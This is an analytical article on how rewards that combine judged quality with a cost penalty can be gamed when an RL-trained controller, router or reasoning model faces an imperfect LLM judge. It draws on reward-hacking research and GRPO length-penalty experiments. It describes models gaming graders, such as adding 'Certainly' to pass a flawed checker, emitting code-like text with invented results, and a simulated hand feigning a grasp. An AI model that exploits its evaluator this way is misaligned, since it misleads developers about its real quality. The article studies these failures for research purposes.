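# How rewards that trade accuracy against cost are gamed when accuracy is a matter of judgement

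## What an accuracy-minus-cost reward is and how it can be gamed

Many AI systems built on large language models contain a controller, a trained component that determines how much computation a task gets. It may control which of several models answers a question, how many copies of a model (agents) work on a problem together, how long a model reasons before it answers, or when the work stops. The controller can be a small separate network, or it can be the reasoning model itself if its training takes the length of its output into account.

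Developers often train controllers by reinforcement learning. The system tries something, a grader returns a number, the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Since developers want good outputs and low spending at the same time, they often fold both into one number, a composite reward. Its simplest form is

R = measured quality − lambda × cost

Cost means tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), calls to a model, or money. Lambda is the amount the reward subtracts for each unit of cost. *e1* (Kleinman, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon's cloud business on controlling reasoning effort, calls the expected value of this reward the net reward and argues that it is the right economic measure of a model's performance. If a user places little value on a task, a long attempt can cost more than the answer is worth.

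A program can measure the formula's cost term exactly by counting tokens, calls and dollars. It can check the quality term as reliably only where an answer key exists, as for a sum or a multiple-choice question. Subjective tasks have no answer key, so people judge the output by opinion, by preference or against a rubric (a written list of criteria). In training, the score comes from human labels or, more cheaply, from an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs. Measured quality is then an estimate of true quality, meaning how good the output is by the standard the designers care about. An output may therefore be rewarded for quality it lacks, whereas the savings it is rewarded for are real.

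### How GRPO turns rewards into training

A common training method for such rewards is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of it into four steps. The model samples a group of outputs for the same prompt. A grader scores each of them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

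advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Last, the training step makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. The effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

Because the group's mean reward is subtracted from each output's reward, only differences between outputs to the same prompt affect training. If a judge scores every output a tenth of a point too high, nothing changes, but if it does this for only one kind of output, the effect is considerable. Rad and colleagues liken the procedure to natural selection, since kinds of output with above-average rewards spread at the expense of the rest. They also note that a kind of output the model never produces cannot spread, however well it would score. A flaw in the judge therefore affects training only if the model produces outputs that benefit from it.

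### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article, defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In reinforcement learning it is usually called reward hacking. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so the arm flipped the red block over. In another, the designers of a boat-racing game added points for hitting green blocks along the course, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same blocks. Both rewards were badly written formulas. In a third example, which is closer to subjective tasks, the weak point was an evaluator's judgement. People watched a simulated hand and judged whether it had grasped a ball, and the hand learned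 to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to how the task is specified, not to the learning algorithm. They add that better algorithms can make it worse, because a strong learner may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. Six years later, in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues, including Krakovna, gathered 26 accounts from researchers across machine learning. They concluded that large models trained on internet-scale data have not removed the problem and can make it worse. Both works collect anecdotes, so they show that gaming occurs in many kinds of system but not how often.

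### A biased judge and a priced path

An illustrative example shows how the cost term affects this problem. A controller can send a task down a shallow path, which costs 1 unit and produces outputs with an average true quality of 0.55, or a deep path, which costs 5 units and averages 0.80. Lambda, the weight on cost, is 0.05. With a perfect judge, the shallow path earns 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 and the deep path earns 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, so the deep path should win narrowly.

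Now let the judge make mistakes, and split its score into parts:

measured quality = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random error. On a graded scale it averages out to zero over many outputs, so it slows training but doesn't change each path's average score. Bias is systematic error, such as extra credit for a confident style. It recurs whenever the same kind of output does, so it stays in the average. Suppose the judge overrates the cheap path's outputs by 0.10 and scores the deep path correctly. The cheap path's reward is now 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60, against 0.55 for the deep path, so training moves the controller towards outputs that are worse by 0.25.

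For the general condition, write q for true quality, b for bias and c for cost. The cheap path wins when

q(cheap) + b(cheap) − lambda × c(cheap) > q(deep) + b(deep) − lambda × c(deep)

which rearranges to

b(cheap) − b(deep) > [q(deep) − q(cheap)] − lambda × [c(deep) − c(cheap)]

To reverse the ranking, the difference in the judge's bias has to exceed the quality gap minus lambda times the cost gap. In the example, this threshold is 0.25 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.05. With lambda at zero it would be 0.25, so the cost penalty reduces the judge error needed by four fifths.

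The most exposed tasks are those where the deep path is only just worth its cost. Any lambda large enough to change the controller's behaviour creates such tasks, because it is meant to move borderline cases to the lower-cost path, and the right-hand side is close to zero for those cases. By the same algebra, a judge that gives extra credit for length would make the controller err in the other direction, choosing the deep path when it isn't worth its cost.

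A grader can become biased through the way it learns. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained reward models (networks that learn to score behaviour from comparisons between examples), froze them, and trained new agents from scratch on their scores. One test used a small world of two rooms, where agents earned the true reward by staying in the inner room. The training data often covered the outer room poorly, and the reward models gave spuriously high scores where coverage was poor. Some of the new agents pursued those scores and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models removed the failure in this world, but McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments were simple and that the remedy may not work in larger ones.

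### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the formal counterpart of this reversal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

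J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′)

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. In the worked example, J1 is true quality minus a penalty for cost, and J2 is measured quality minus the same penalty. Policy π always takes the low-cost path, and π′ always takes the deep one. The pair is hackable because switching from π′ to π raises J2 from 0.55 to 0.60 but lowers J1 from 0.55 to 0.50.

An incomplete reward can still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms. If the reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together, which reverses the owner's ranking. If it counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never reverses the owner's ranking.

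Their main theorem is that such harmless mismatches disappear once policies can vary continuously. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, at least two actions, every state reachable, and rewards that depend on the current step, not on earlier history. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set. Roughly, this means that some policy in the set stays inside it when its action probabilities shift slightly in any direction. Under these conditions, if two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant across the set, they rank all policies in the set identically. The open-set condition holds for the set of all policies whose choices depend only on the current state. It also holds for the subset of these that score within a fixed margin of the best, so considering only good policies does not avoid the result. In a finite set of policies, however, if at least two differ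 in the states and actions they visit, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

A controller that samples its choices has probabilities that vary continuously, so it is closer to the theorem's case than to the finite one. The theorem does not settle whether the policies that a particular neural network can represent contain an open set. Taken at face value, it implies that a composite reward with a biased judge is hackable unless the bias preserves the ranking of every policy. This is weaker than it sounds, because the definition of hackability is symmetric and so counts reversals that would never come up in training. Skalse and colleagues describe the definition as arguably too strict and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

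### Random errors and the effective price

Noise can average to zero on a graded scale. On a pass/fail score it cannot, because the grader can only mark a good output down and a bad output up. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs that the grader passes, and g the false-negative rate, the share of good outputs that it fails. If a share q of a path's outputs is truly good, the share that passes is

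q × (1 − g) + (1 − q) × f = f + (1 − f − g) × q

The leading f is the same for both paths, so it cancels when we compare them, leaving the true quality gap multiplied by 1 − f − g. The grader's errors don't change the cost gap, because the system counts cost exactly. The controller therefore ranks the two paths as it would with a perfect grader and a cost weight of lambda / (1 − f − g).

With f = g = 0.2 the factor is 0.6, and the effective lambda rises from 0.05 to about 0.083. The quality gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15, which is less than the 0.20 that the reward subtracts for the deep path's extra cost. The cheap path's reward is 0.53 − 0.05 = 0.48, and the deep path's is 0.68 − 0.25 = 0.43. The grader's error rates were the same on both paths, so the cheap outputs did nothing to mislead it. The deep path lost more because it had more good outputs for the grader to reject by mistake. In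 this example the deep path has the higher reward only while f and g add up to less than 0.2.

Real graders often do worse than that. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors in reinforcement learning, and the table applies some of the survey's error rates to the worked example. The table treats the errors as random, which is generous to the model-based graders.

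| Grader | False positives | False negatives | 1 − f − g | Measured quality gap | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.25 | deep, by 0.05 |
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 0.22 | deep, by 0.02 |
| Weak LLM judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 | 0.21 | deep, by 0.01 |
| Weak LLM judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 | 0.19 | cheap, by 0.01 |
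| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 0.15 | cheap, by 0.05 |
| LLM judge, mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 0.13 | cheap, by 0.07 |

The example has a narrow margin by design, so the table doesn't show how often such reversals happen. With lambda at 0.02, the deep path would still have the higher reward in every row. The table does show that error rates within the ordinary range can cause a reversal when the margin is narrow.

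This result differs from the usual one in the literature because of the cost term. Rad and colleagues analyse GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no cost term, where the sign of the same quantity, 1 − f − g, alone determines the direction of learning. Above zero, the share of bad outputs shrinks towards zero, though more slowly than with a clean grader. At zero, the share has no systematic trend, and below zero the bad outputs take over. In their runs on Python programming tasks with synthetic errors, the boundary appeared at the predicted point. Once the reward includes cost, the threshold for 1 − f − g rises from zero to lambda times the cost gap divided by the quality gap, which is 0.8 in the example. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not help the deep path either, since it scales the quality difference and the cost difference by the same number.

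Experiments with no cost term in the reward show much, but not all, of the tolerance for errors that the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark after the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. The loss was small because the reward measured quality alone. Flipping 40% of rewards makes the factor 0.2, so the same errors in a composite reward would multiply the effective price by five. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, broke down with 30% of rewards flipped, though the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate.

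Designers who know the grader's error rates can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the grader as a channel with separate false-positive and false-negative rates and derive a corrected reward that is right on average. An equivalent correction in the worked example is to multiply lambda by 1 − f − g, which lowers it to 0.03. The deep path's extra cost then falls to 0.12, and the measured gap of 0.15 again exceeds it. This works only if f and g are the same for every kind of output, which is often not the case with a learned judge.

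### Four causes of cheap, poor outputs

When a controller drifts towards short, weak outputs, the remedy depends on whether it is exploiting its judge or doing something quite different.

The designers may have set lambda, the weight on cost, too high. With a perfect judge, the deep path in the example wins only while lambda is below 0.0625. At 0.07 the cheap path leads by 0.48 to 0.45, and a controller that takes it is optimising the formula correctly. Kleinman and colleagues observe that a fixed lambda also penalises complex tasks disproportionately when the reward does not adjust for difficulty. If a harder task needed 7 units on the deep path for the same gain of 0.25, the extra cost would be 0.30 and the controller would take the cheap path. This could also be called gaming under the broad definition by Krakovna and colleagues, since a wrong lambda also makes the reward differ from what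 the designers want. It seems better to keep the word for errors in measured quality, because a better judge would not correct a wrong lambda.

Random error has the same effect as a heavier penalty on cost, for the reason just derived. The pair of rewards is then hackable in the formal sense, even though the controller has not found or reproduced any weakness in the grader. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise as error that is independent of the prompt and the output, given the true verdict. The rates of such error stay constant throughout training, so one can recognise this case by checking them.

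Exploiting a judge's bias is gaming in the strict sense. The controller's outputs score well because the judge is wrong about a particular kind of output, and training makes that kind more common. Egashira and colleagues studied this process in isolation by training small models on decimal sums with a deliberately flawed checker. When the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models opened their answers with it, kept mostly correct reasoning, and stopped improving early. When the trigger was "python", they began writing code-like text followed by an invented result. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi, against 85.6% with a checker without flaws. The outcomes differed because of the behaviour that accompanied each word and how often the models produced it before training. Moderate random errors in the same set-up mostly just delayed learning.

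The average error rate before training predicted these outcomes poorly. One flawed checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. Another accepted them on only one side, so it made strictly fewer errors at the start, but it led to worse results. In the two-sided case, the false-positive rate climbed to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. A rising false-positive rate is a sign of exploitation, and so is measured quality that holds up while true quality falls. These experiments used planted flaws and simple arithmetic, and naturally occurring flaws can be more benign. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines software tests that accept too much but still separate right from wrong on average, and the theory predicts that such tests will not amplify wrong answers. Judges of subjective work have both exploitable and benign flaws. When experimenters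 planted eight biases in LLM judges, trained models exploited six of them.

None of these studies penalized cost. The worked example suggests that if they had, the cost of triggering a flaw in the judge would matter, because when two outputs mislead the judge equally, the shorter one earns more. Gupta and Joshi mention LLM judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon, and hardly any output would incur a smaller cost penalty.

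The last cause of collapse, in which outputs shrink to almost nothing and true quality falls, is the training algorithm. It can cause collapse even when lambda is sensible and the grader is accurate. When every output in a group fails, a pass/fail reward alone gives them all an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the group; Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common. Subtracting a cost makes the rewards differ, but only because the costs differ. If one failed output has a cost of 1 and another has a cost of 5, their rewards at a lambda of 0.05 are −0.05 and −0.25, and their advantages after normalisation are about +0.71 and −0.71. At a lambda of 0.0005 the advantages are the same, because lambda appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels (apart from a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator). A pair in which the deep output succeeds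 and the lower-cost one fails also yields advantages of 0.71 and −0.71, this time in favour of the deep output. So on problems that the model cannot yet solve, GRPO pushes towards brevity as hard as it pushes towards correctness elsewhere, whatever lambda the designers chose.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes a related loss of information when GRPO normalises a sum of several rewards. If GRPO compares two outputs on two pass/fail rewards and one output earns neither, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. In mathematics training with one reward for correctness and another for keeping within a length limit, the correctness score began to fall after about 400 steps. It kept rising when the researchers normalised each reward separately before adding them. The rewards were the same in both runs, so the decline came from the algorithm.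 It does not look like exploitation of a grader, because the measured score itself fell.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation would restore lambda's influence in the group of failed outputs, where a lambda of 0.05 would give advantages of +0.10 and −0.10. This change does not always work, however. When Liu and colleagues tried it while training models to call software tools, correctness improved but the reward for correct formatting failed to converge. They also found that if one objective is much easier than the others, models often maximise it regardless of the weights. Brevity is usually easier to achieve than accuracy, and length penalties have badly damaged models' reasoning even in mathematics, where an answer key leaves little judge bias to exploit.

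## Mathematics training in which length penalties destroy the reasoning

A length penalty can remove waste from a model's answers without making them less accurate. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with length penalties of various strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems, their best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version trained without a penalty solved 19.5% with over 12,000. In several other experiments, however, training kept shortening the answers until the model failed at problems it used to solve, even though a program checked every answer against a key.

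### One model, eleven rewards

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this collapse by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open reasoning model, separately with each of 11 rewards. Each run lasted 1,200 steps of GRPO with 16 sampled answers per problem. The main test was MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of them, and its answers averaged 5,553 tokens.

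In the most controlled comparison, a correct answer earned one point plus a bonus for brevity:

reward for a correct answer = 1 + 0.3 × (1 − length / 8,192)

Training limited reasoning to 8,192 tokens. The runs differed only in the weight on the length of wrong answers, except for one repeat with a different random seed. The table gives accuracy and mean tokens on MATH-500.

| Step | Weight 0, run A | Weight 0, run B | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.10 |
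|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
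| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

With a length term on correct answers only, run A ended at 84.4% accuracy and 2,255 tokens, while run B collapsed to 59.6% and 591 tokens. Training that also put a length weight of 0.01 on wrong answers, a thirtieth of the weight on correct ones, ended at 65.8% and 901 tokens. Lee and colleagues conclude that any continuous length signal on wrong answers makes training much more likely to collapse, and that removing it is necessary but not sufficient to prevent collapse.

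Five runs are weak evidence for this. Run B, which had no length term on wrong answers, looks almost the same as the run with a weight of 0.01 until step 800. The run with the heaviest weight took the longest to collapse. If every run had a 50% chance of collapsing regardless of its weight, all three weighted runs would still collapse one time in eight.

The runs show that the reward formula did not favour collapse. A correct answer can earn at most 1.3, so a model with 59.6% accuracy earns at most 0.775 on average, while the original model would earn at least 0.888 even without a brevity bonus. (This comparison uses test accuracy as a stand-in for accuracy on the training problems and ignores a separate point for formatting.) An excessive length penalty therefore cannot explain run B, and answers were checked against a key, so there was no judge to exploit. That leaves the training algorithm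 as the most likely of the four causes of short, poor outputs.

### How wrong answers can push towards brevity

Lee and colleagues trace the collapse to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. They describe two effects, and for both they assume that a longer wrong answer earns less.

One is a steady pressure in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. If the model solves a problem 70% of the time, 99.7% of its groups of 16 are mixed. The standard deviation is about 0.46, nearly all of it due to the gap between right and wrong answers. A long wrong answer gets a slightly lower advantage than a short one in the same group, and the difference accumulates over many updates.

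The pressure is very small, though. At a weight of 0.01, an extra 1,000 tokens lowers a wrong answer's reward by 0.0012 and its advantage by about 0.003. They lower a correct answer's advantage by about 0.08, because the brevity bonus has thirty times the weight. The wrong answers in mixed groups therefore seem unlikely to determine whether training stays stable or collapses.

The other effect comes from groups in which every answer is wrong, where, as explained earlier, the weight on length cancels out of the advantages. Two wrong answers of 900 and 1,000 tokens, with a penalty of 0.01 × length / 8,192, show that the size of the length difference cancels too:

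1. The rewards are −0.00110 and −0.00122, with a mean of −0.00116.
2. Each reward lies 0.00006 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also 0.00006.
3. Dividing one by the other gives advantages of +1 for the shorter answer and −1 for the longer.

With lengths of 999 and 1,000 tokens, or with a weight of 0.3, the advantages are still +1 and −1. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives the ±0.71 of the earlier example.)

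The advantage stays finite as the two lengths converge, because the standard deviation shrinks in exact proportion to the difference. Lee and colleagues mistakenly write that it diverges to infinity. Even in a group of 16, no advantage can exceed the square root of 15, about 3.9. In practice, implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which shrinks the advantages further. A constant of 0.0001 would cut those in the example from ±1 to ±0.38.

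Groups with 16 wrong answers are rare, too. On a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, they make up 2.8% of groups. Groups with 16 correct answers are much more common for a model this good. If it solved every problem 88.8% of the time, they would make up 15% of groups. The arithmetic is the same in these groups because the rewards differ only by length, and the brevity bonus alone pushes the model toward shorter answers. This is close to the second pathway that Lee and colleagues propose, in which training over-compresses correct answers in only some runs. It needs no penalty on wrong answers, so it could account for run B.

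### A sign to check

The general formula printed in the paper does not match this analysis. For a wrong answer it reduces to

reward = −weight × (1 − length / 8,192)

The term in brackets shrinks as the answer gets longer, so the amount subtracted shrinks too. With a weight of 0.01, the 900-token answer gets a reward of −0.0089 and the 1,000-token answer gets −0.0088. The longer answer now has the higher reward, and the two advantages swap. A later list of exact formulas has the same sign for the runs at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, so the sign is not a slip in a single line.

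The formulas may be misprints, which can only be checked against the training code. If the code subtracted more for longer wrong answers, the formulas are wrong and the explanation remains possible. If the code followed the formulas, all three weighted runs rewarded wrong answers for being longer. The proposed mechanism would then have worked against the collapse, and the brevity bonus on correct answers would be the most likely cause.

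The published methods that Lee and colleagues tested also do not settle whether penalising the length of wrong answers causes the collapse. Training with a uniform penalty of 0.3 × length / 8,192 on all answers collapsed to 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens, which fits that explanation. But GRPO-LEAD, as Lee and colleagues list it, gives every wrong answer a flat −1 regardless of length, and it also collapsed, to 55.8% and 1,005 tokens. Zhang and Zuo (2025), who introduced GRPO-LEAD, likewise describe a length-dependent reward for accuracy and a separate penalty for wrong answers. The method therefore applies its length signal only to correct answers, yet Lee and colleagues count it among the eight methods that they say penalise the length of wrong answers and all collapsed.

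### Correct-only rewards in other experiments

Results from other groups suggest that penalizing length only in correct answers gives little protection by itself. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (Dai, Liu and Si, 2025) trained the larger Qwen3-8B with a reward that gave wrong answers zero whatever their length. At an early checkpoint the penalty seemed to work, as accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 93.4% to 94.2% and length had fallen from 5,577 tokens to 2,874. With further training, accuracy fell to 86.0% and length to 507 tokens. On AIME 2024, accuracy dropped from 74.1% to 32.1%.

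The remedy was to rank the problems in each batch by how often the model answers them correctly, and to apply the length penalty only to the top fifth. Answers to the other problems score 1 if correct and 0 if not. The trained model then averaged 83.4% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 81.9% for the original model, and its outputs were 47% shorter.

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You're Right*, also restrict the length term to correct answers, but they add two conditions. An answer loses reward only if it exceeds the shortest correct answer to the same problem by more than a set margin, and the term switches off whenever accuracy in the batch falls too far below its best level so far. In one mathematics set-up, this reward cut the average length during training by a third and left MATH-500 accuracy at 80.6%, against 81.4% without any length term. An older correct-only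 reward without those conditions reduced accuracy to 57.8%. Lee and colleagues describe Yuan and colleagues' reward as algebraically equivalent to their own correct-only version, but their version lacks the two conditions, which seem to have made the difference.

There is also a case in which a penalty on wrong answers did not lead to collapse. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, subtracted a price for length from all answers, right or wrong. With a fixed price, accuracy and length both dropped sharply around step 100. They then adjusted the price at every step:

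new price = old price + 0.001 × (current accuracy − 0.62), and never below zero

The figure of 0.62 is the model's accuracy at the start of training. With this rule, training remained stable, length fell by more than half and accuracy fell by less than four points. Su and Cardie sampled only four answers per problem, so on a problem with a 20% success rate, all the answers would be wrong in 41% of groups, compared with 2.8% for groups of 16. This run would therefore have been at risk of collapse if any positive length penalty on wrong answers were enough to cause it. However, the penalty's weight was at or near zero for most of the training, and at exactly zero there is no pressure to shorten answers.

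### The three parts of ACOER

Lee and colleagues call their own remedy ACOER, short for adaptive correct-only efficiency reward. Wrong answers get no length term. A correct answer earns

1 + w × log(1 + 5 × (1 − length / budget)) / log 6

where both the weight w and the budget change during training.

The logarithm gives diminishing returns for shortening an answer. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, an answer of 500 tokens gets 70% of the full bonus and an answer of 250 tokens gets 87%. As printed, the logarithm is undefined for any answer longer than 1.2 times the budget, so an implementation has to cap it.

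The budget is 85% of a moving average of correct answers' lengths, with a floor of 512 tokens. Lee and colleagues argue that a fixed limit would increasingly reward small savings as answers get shorter, but the linear bonus in their own comparison gives the same reward for every token saved. A shrinking budget makes each token count for more. Because the budget is always below the current average, it also falls as the model approaches it. The floor and the weight are probably what stabilise training.

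The weight starts at 0.02. After 200 steps it grows by 2% per step, up to 0.50, unless average accuracy has fallen by two points or more over the last 100 steps, in which case it shrinks by 5% per step, down to 0.01. This resembles Su and Cardie's rule, except that the weight never reaches zero. The difference matters in groups where all 16 answers are correct, because normalisation cancels any nonzero weight there, just as it cancels the penalty in the 900-token example. Lowering the weight therefore reduces the pressure to shorten answers only in groups with both correct and incorrect answers.

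ACOER scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than the original model. GRPO with no length term kept accuracy at 88.8% but used 4,091 tokens. On MATH-Hard, ACOER raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.1% and cut tokens by 56%. Its gain on AIME 2025, from 30.0% to 36.7%, is two more problems out of 30. Lee and colleagues caution that ACOER's small accuracy gains over stable alternatives are not statistically significant. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, accuracy held at 97.7% with 79% fewer tokens, but on the hardest level it fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

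These results come from a single run of one small model. One of the two runs with the fixed correct-only bonus also avoided collapse, so a single stable run is weak evidence that the adaptive parts prevent it.

### Rival diagnoses

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, blame wrong answers for the opposite reason: they carry no length term. The reward they criticise is 1 − γ × length for a correct answer, where γ is a fixed price per token, and zero for a wrong one. If p is the share of correct answers in the group, subtracting the group mean gives a correct answer the advantage

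(1 − p) − γ × (length − p × mean length of correct answers)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and those 4 average 1,000 tokens. The formula compares each of them with a baseline of 250 tokens, so even a correct answer of average length loses 750γ. Peng and colleagues call this the dilution of the length baseline. Like Kleinman and colleagues, they object that a fixed penalty per token is too harsh on hard problems, and they add that it is too lenient on easy ones.

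The dilution does follow from the algebra, but it lowers the advantage of every correct answer in the group by the same amount. Training still favours the same correct answers over the others, but reinforces all of them less. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reverses much of this reduction. If all correct answers have the same length and the penalty reduces each one's reward from 1 to 0.7, the normalised advantages are the same as without a penalty.

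The remedy, DDCA, calculates separate advantages for correctness and length. It compares each correct answer's length only with those of other correct answers, then multiplies the length advantage by p, so that the pressure to shorten answers weakens on problems the model mostly fails. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DDCA averaged 68.5% accuracy over four benchmarks with 4,908 tokens. Training for correctness alone gave 68.1% with 6,061 tokens, and GRPO with a linear length penalty gave 64.6% with 4,747.

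When Peng and colleagues removed the multiplication by p, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, no better than before training. When they kept the multiplication but compared lengths across the whole group, accuracy on MATH-500 stayed about the same and outputs grew from 3,248 to 3,973 tokens. Dilution should have made this version penalise length too much, but it shortened answers too little. Their evidence therefore supports easing the pressure on hard problems more than it supports the dilution account. Even the claim about easy problems is doubtful, since the linear penalty did some of its worst damage on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Outputs there shrank from 1,683 to 421 tokens and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%.

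*DLER* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, attributes the loss of accuracy to poor optimisation, including biased estimates of the advantage, rather than to the form of the penalty. Its training recipe simply truncates long answers and normalises rewards over the whole batch, and it reportedly cut length by over 70% with better accuracy than earlier methods. Batch-wide normalisation would also limit the effect of length differences in a group where every answer is wrong, because the spread of rewards across a batch normally includes the large gap between right and wrong answers, and a difference of 100 tokens is small by comparison.

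### When no answer is correct

Apart from truncation, the remedies that worked all reduce the pressure to be brief where the model is failing, which they identify by counting correct answers. An LLM judge that gives one story 0.62 and another 0.71 provides no correct answers to count. Designers could treat any score above 0.7 as a success, but then a story at 0.71 would receive the whole brevity bonus and a story at 0.69 none of it, even though the judge's random error may be larger than the difference. If the judge overrated some kind of short, weak story enough to put it above the cut-off, those stories would receive the bonus too.

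This difficulty does not always arise when a subject seems subjective. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) describes a length penalty on a yes-or-no task about flaws in stories. Accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9%, and the mean output fell from 115 tokens to 17. For long-form writing, the paper offers only the hypothesis that such a penalty may be hard to balance. Peng and colleagues also list open-ended and creative writing as unexplored, since their method assumes that correctness is binary and verifiable.

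The adaptive rules have another weakness when a judge does the scoring. In mathematics, measured accuracy falls when the reasoning collapses, and ACOER then reduces the weight on brevity. If a biased judge kept giving high scores to stories as they got shorter and worse, the same rule would keep raising the weight by 2% a step until it reached its ceiling.

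## Model routers that are paid for savings only when the answer succeeds

A model router is a controller that chooses which of several language models handles a query. Prices differ enough to make the choice matter. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, measured 86% accuracy for GPT-5 and 48% for the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, with GPT-5 costing 120 times as much per question. An additive reward would credit a router with the saving even when the small model's answer was wrong. xRouter, a system from Salesforce, has a gated reward instead, much like the correct-only length bonuses in mathematics:

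R = success × (K − lambda × C)

Success is 1 or 0, K is a fixed bonus, and C is the total cost of the model calls. A failed answer earns nothing, however cheap it was.

### xRouter's training and results

The router is a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It can answer a query directly or call other models, and after a call it can write its own answer or pass on one of the replies. Qian and colleagues trained it on reasoning problems of mixed difficulty, plus chit-chat and factual lookups that it could safely answer alone. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and varied the list of available models and their prices during training.

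On Olympiad Bench, a set of competition problems, the router trained with a lambda of 2 reached 83% accuracy. GPT-5 in the same role reached 84% at nearly nine times the cost. But GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model with no router training, cost about half as much as the trained router on all eight benchmarks, and its accuracy was within six points of the router's on each.

The router did worse on MT-Bench, where a language model grades open-ended conversation. Three versions of xRouter scored between 8.0 and 8.3 out of 10, while GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models the router could call, scored 8.7 on its own at less than a tenth of the cost. Training concentrated on reasoning problems, so the router seems to have transferred poorly to open-ended work rather than exploited a judge.

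Raising lambda did not reliably reduce spending. The router trained with a lambda of 3 cost more than the one with a lambda of 2 on six of the eight benchmarks. On AIME 2025, the lambda-3 router spent 44% less, but accuracy dropped from 77% to 50%. Qian and colleagues suggest that an extreme lambda damages accuracy, and that training then changes spending in unpredictable ways to recover it. Group normalisation may contribute, because lambda cancels in groups where every attempt succeeds. This would not apply if the implementation discards such groups, as DAPO can. Each setting had only one router, so chance could also explain much of the pattern.

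Qian and colleagues hoped the router would learn to switch models after seeing intermediate results, or to refine an answer across several models. Instead, it learned to pick a model and format the reply. They blame weak exploration and write that the router "learns to avoid failure rather than to excel". The reward also encourages this, since it is no higher for an excellent answer than for one that merely succeeds, and each extra call lowers it. Their implementation also disabled simultaneous and chained calls, which would rule out some of the strategies they hoped for. Some base models barely learned to route. Qwen3-4B, for example, kept trying to solve problems by itself.

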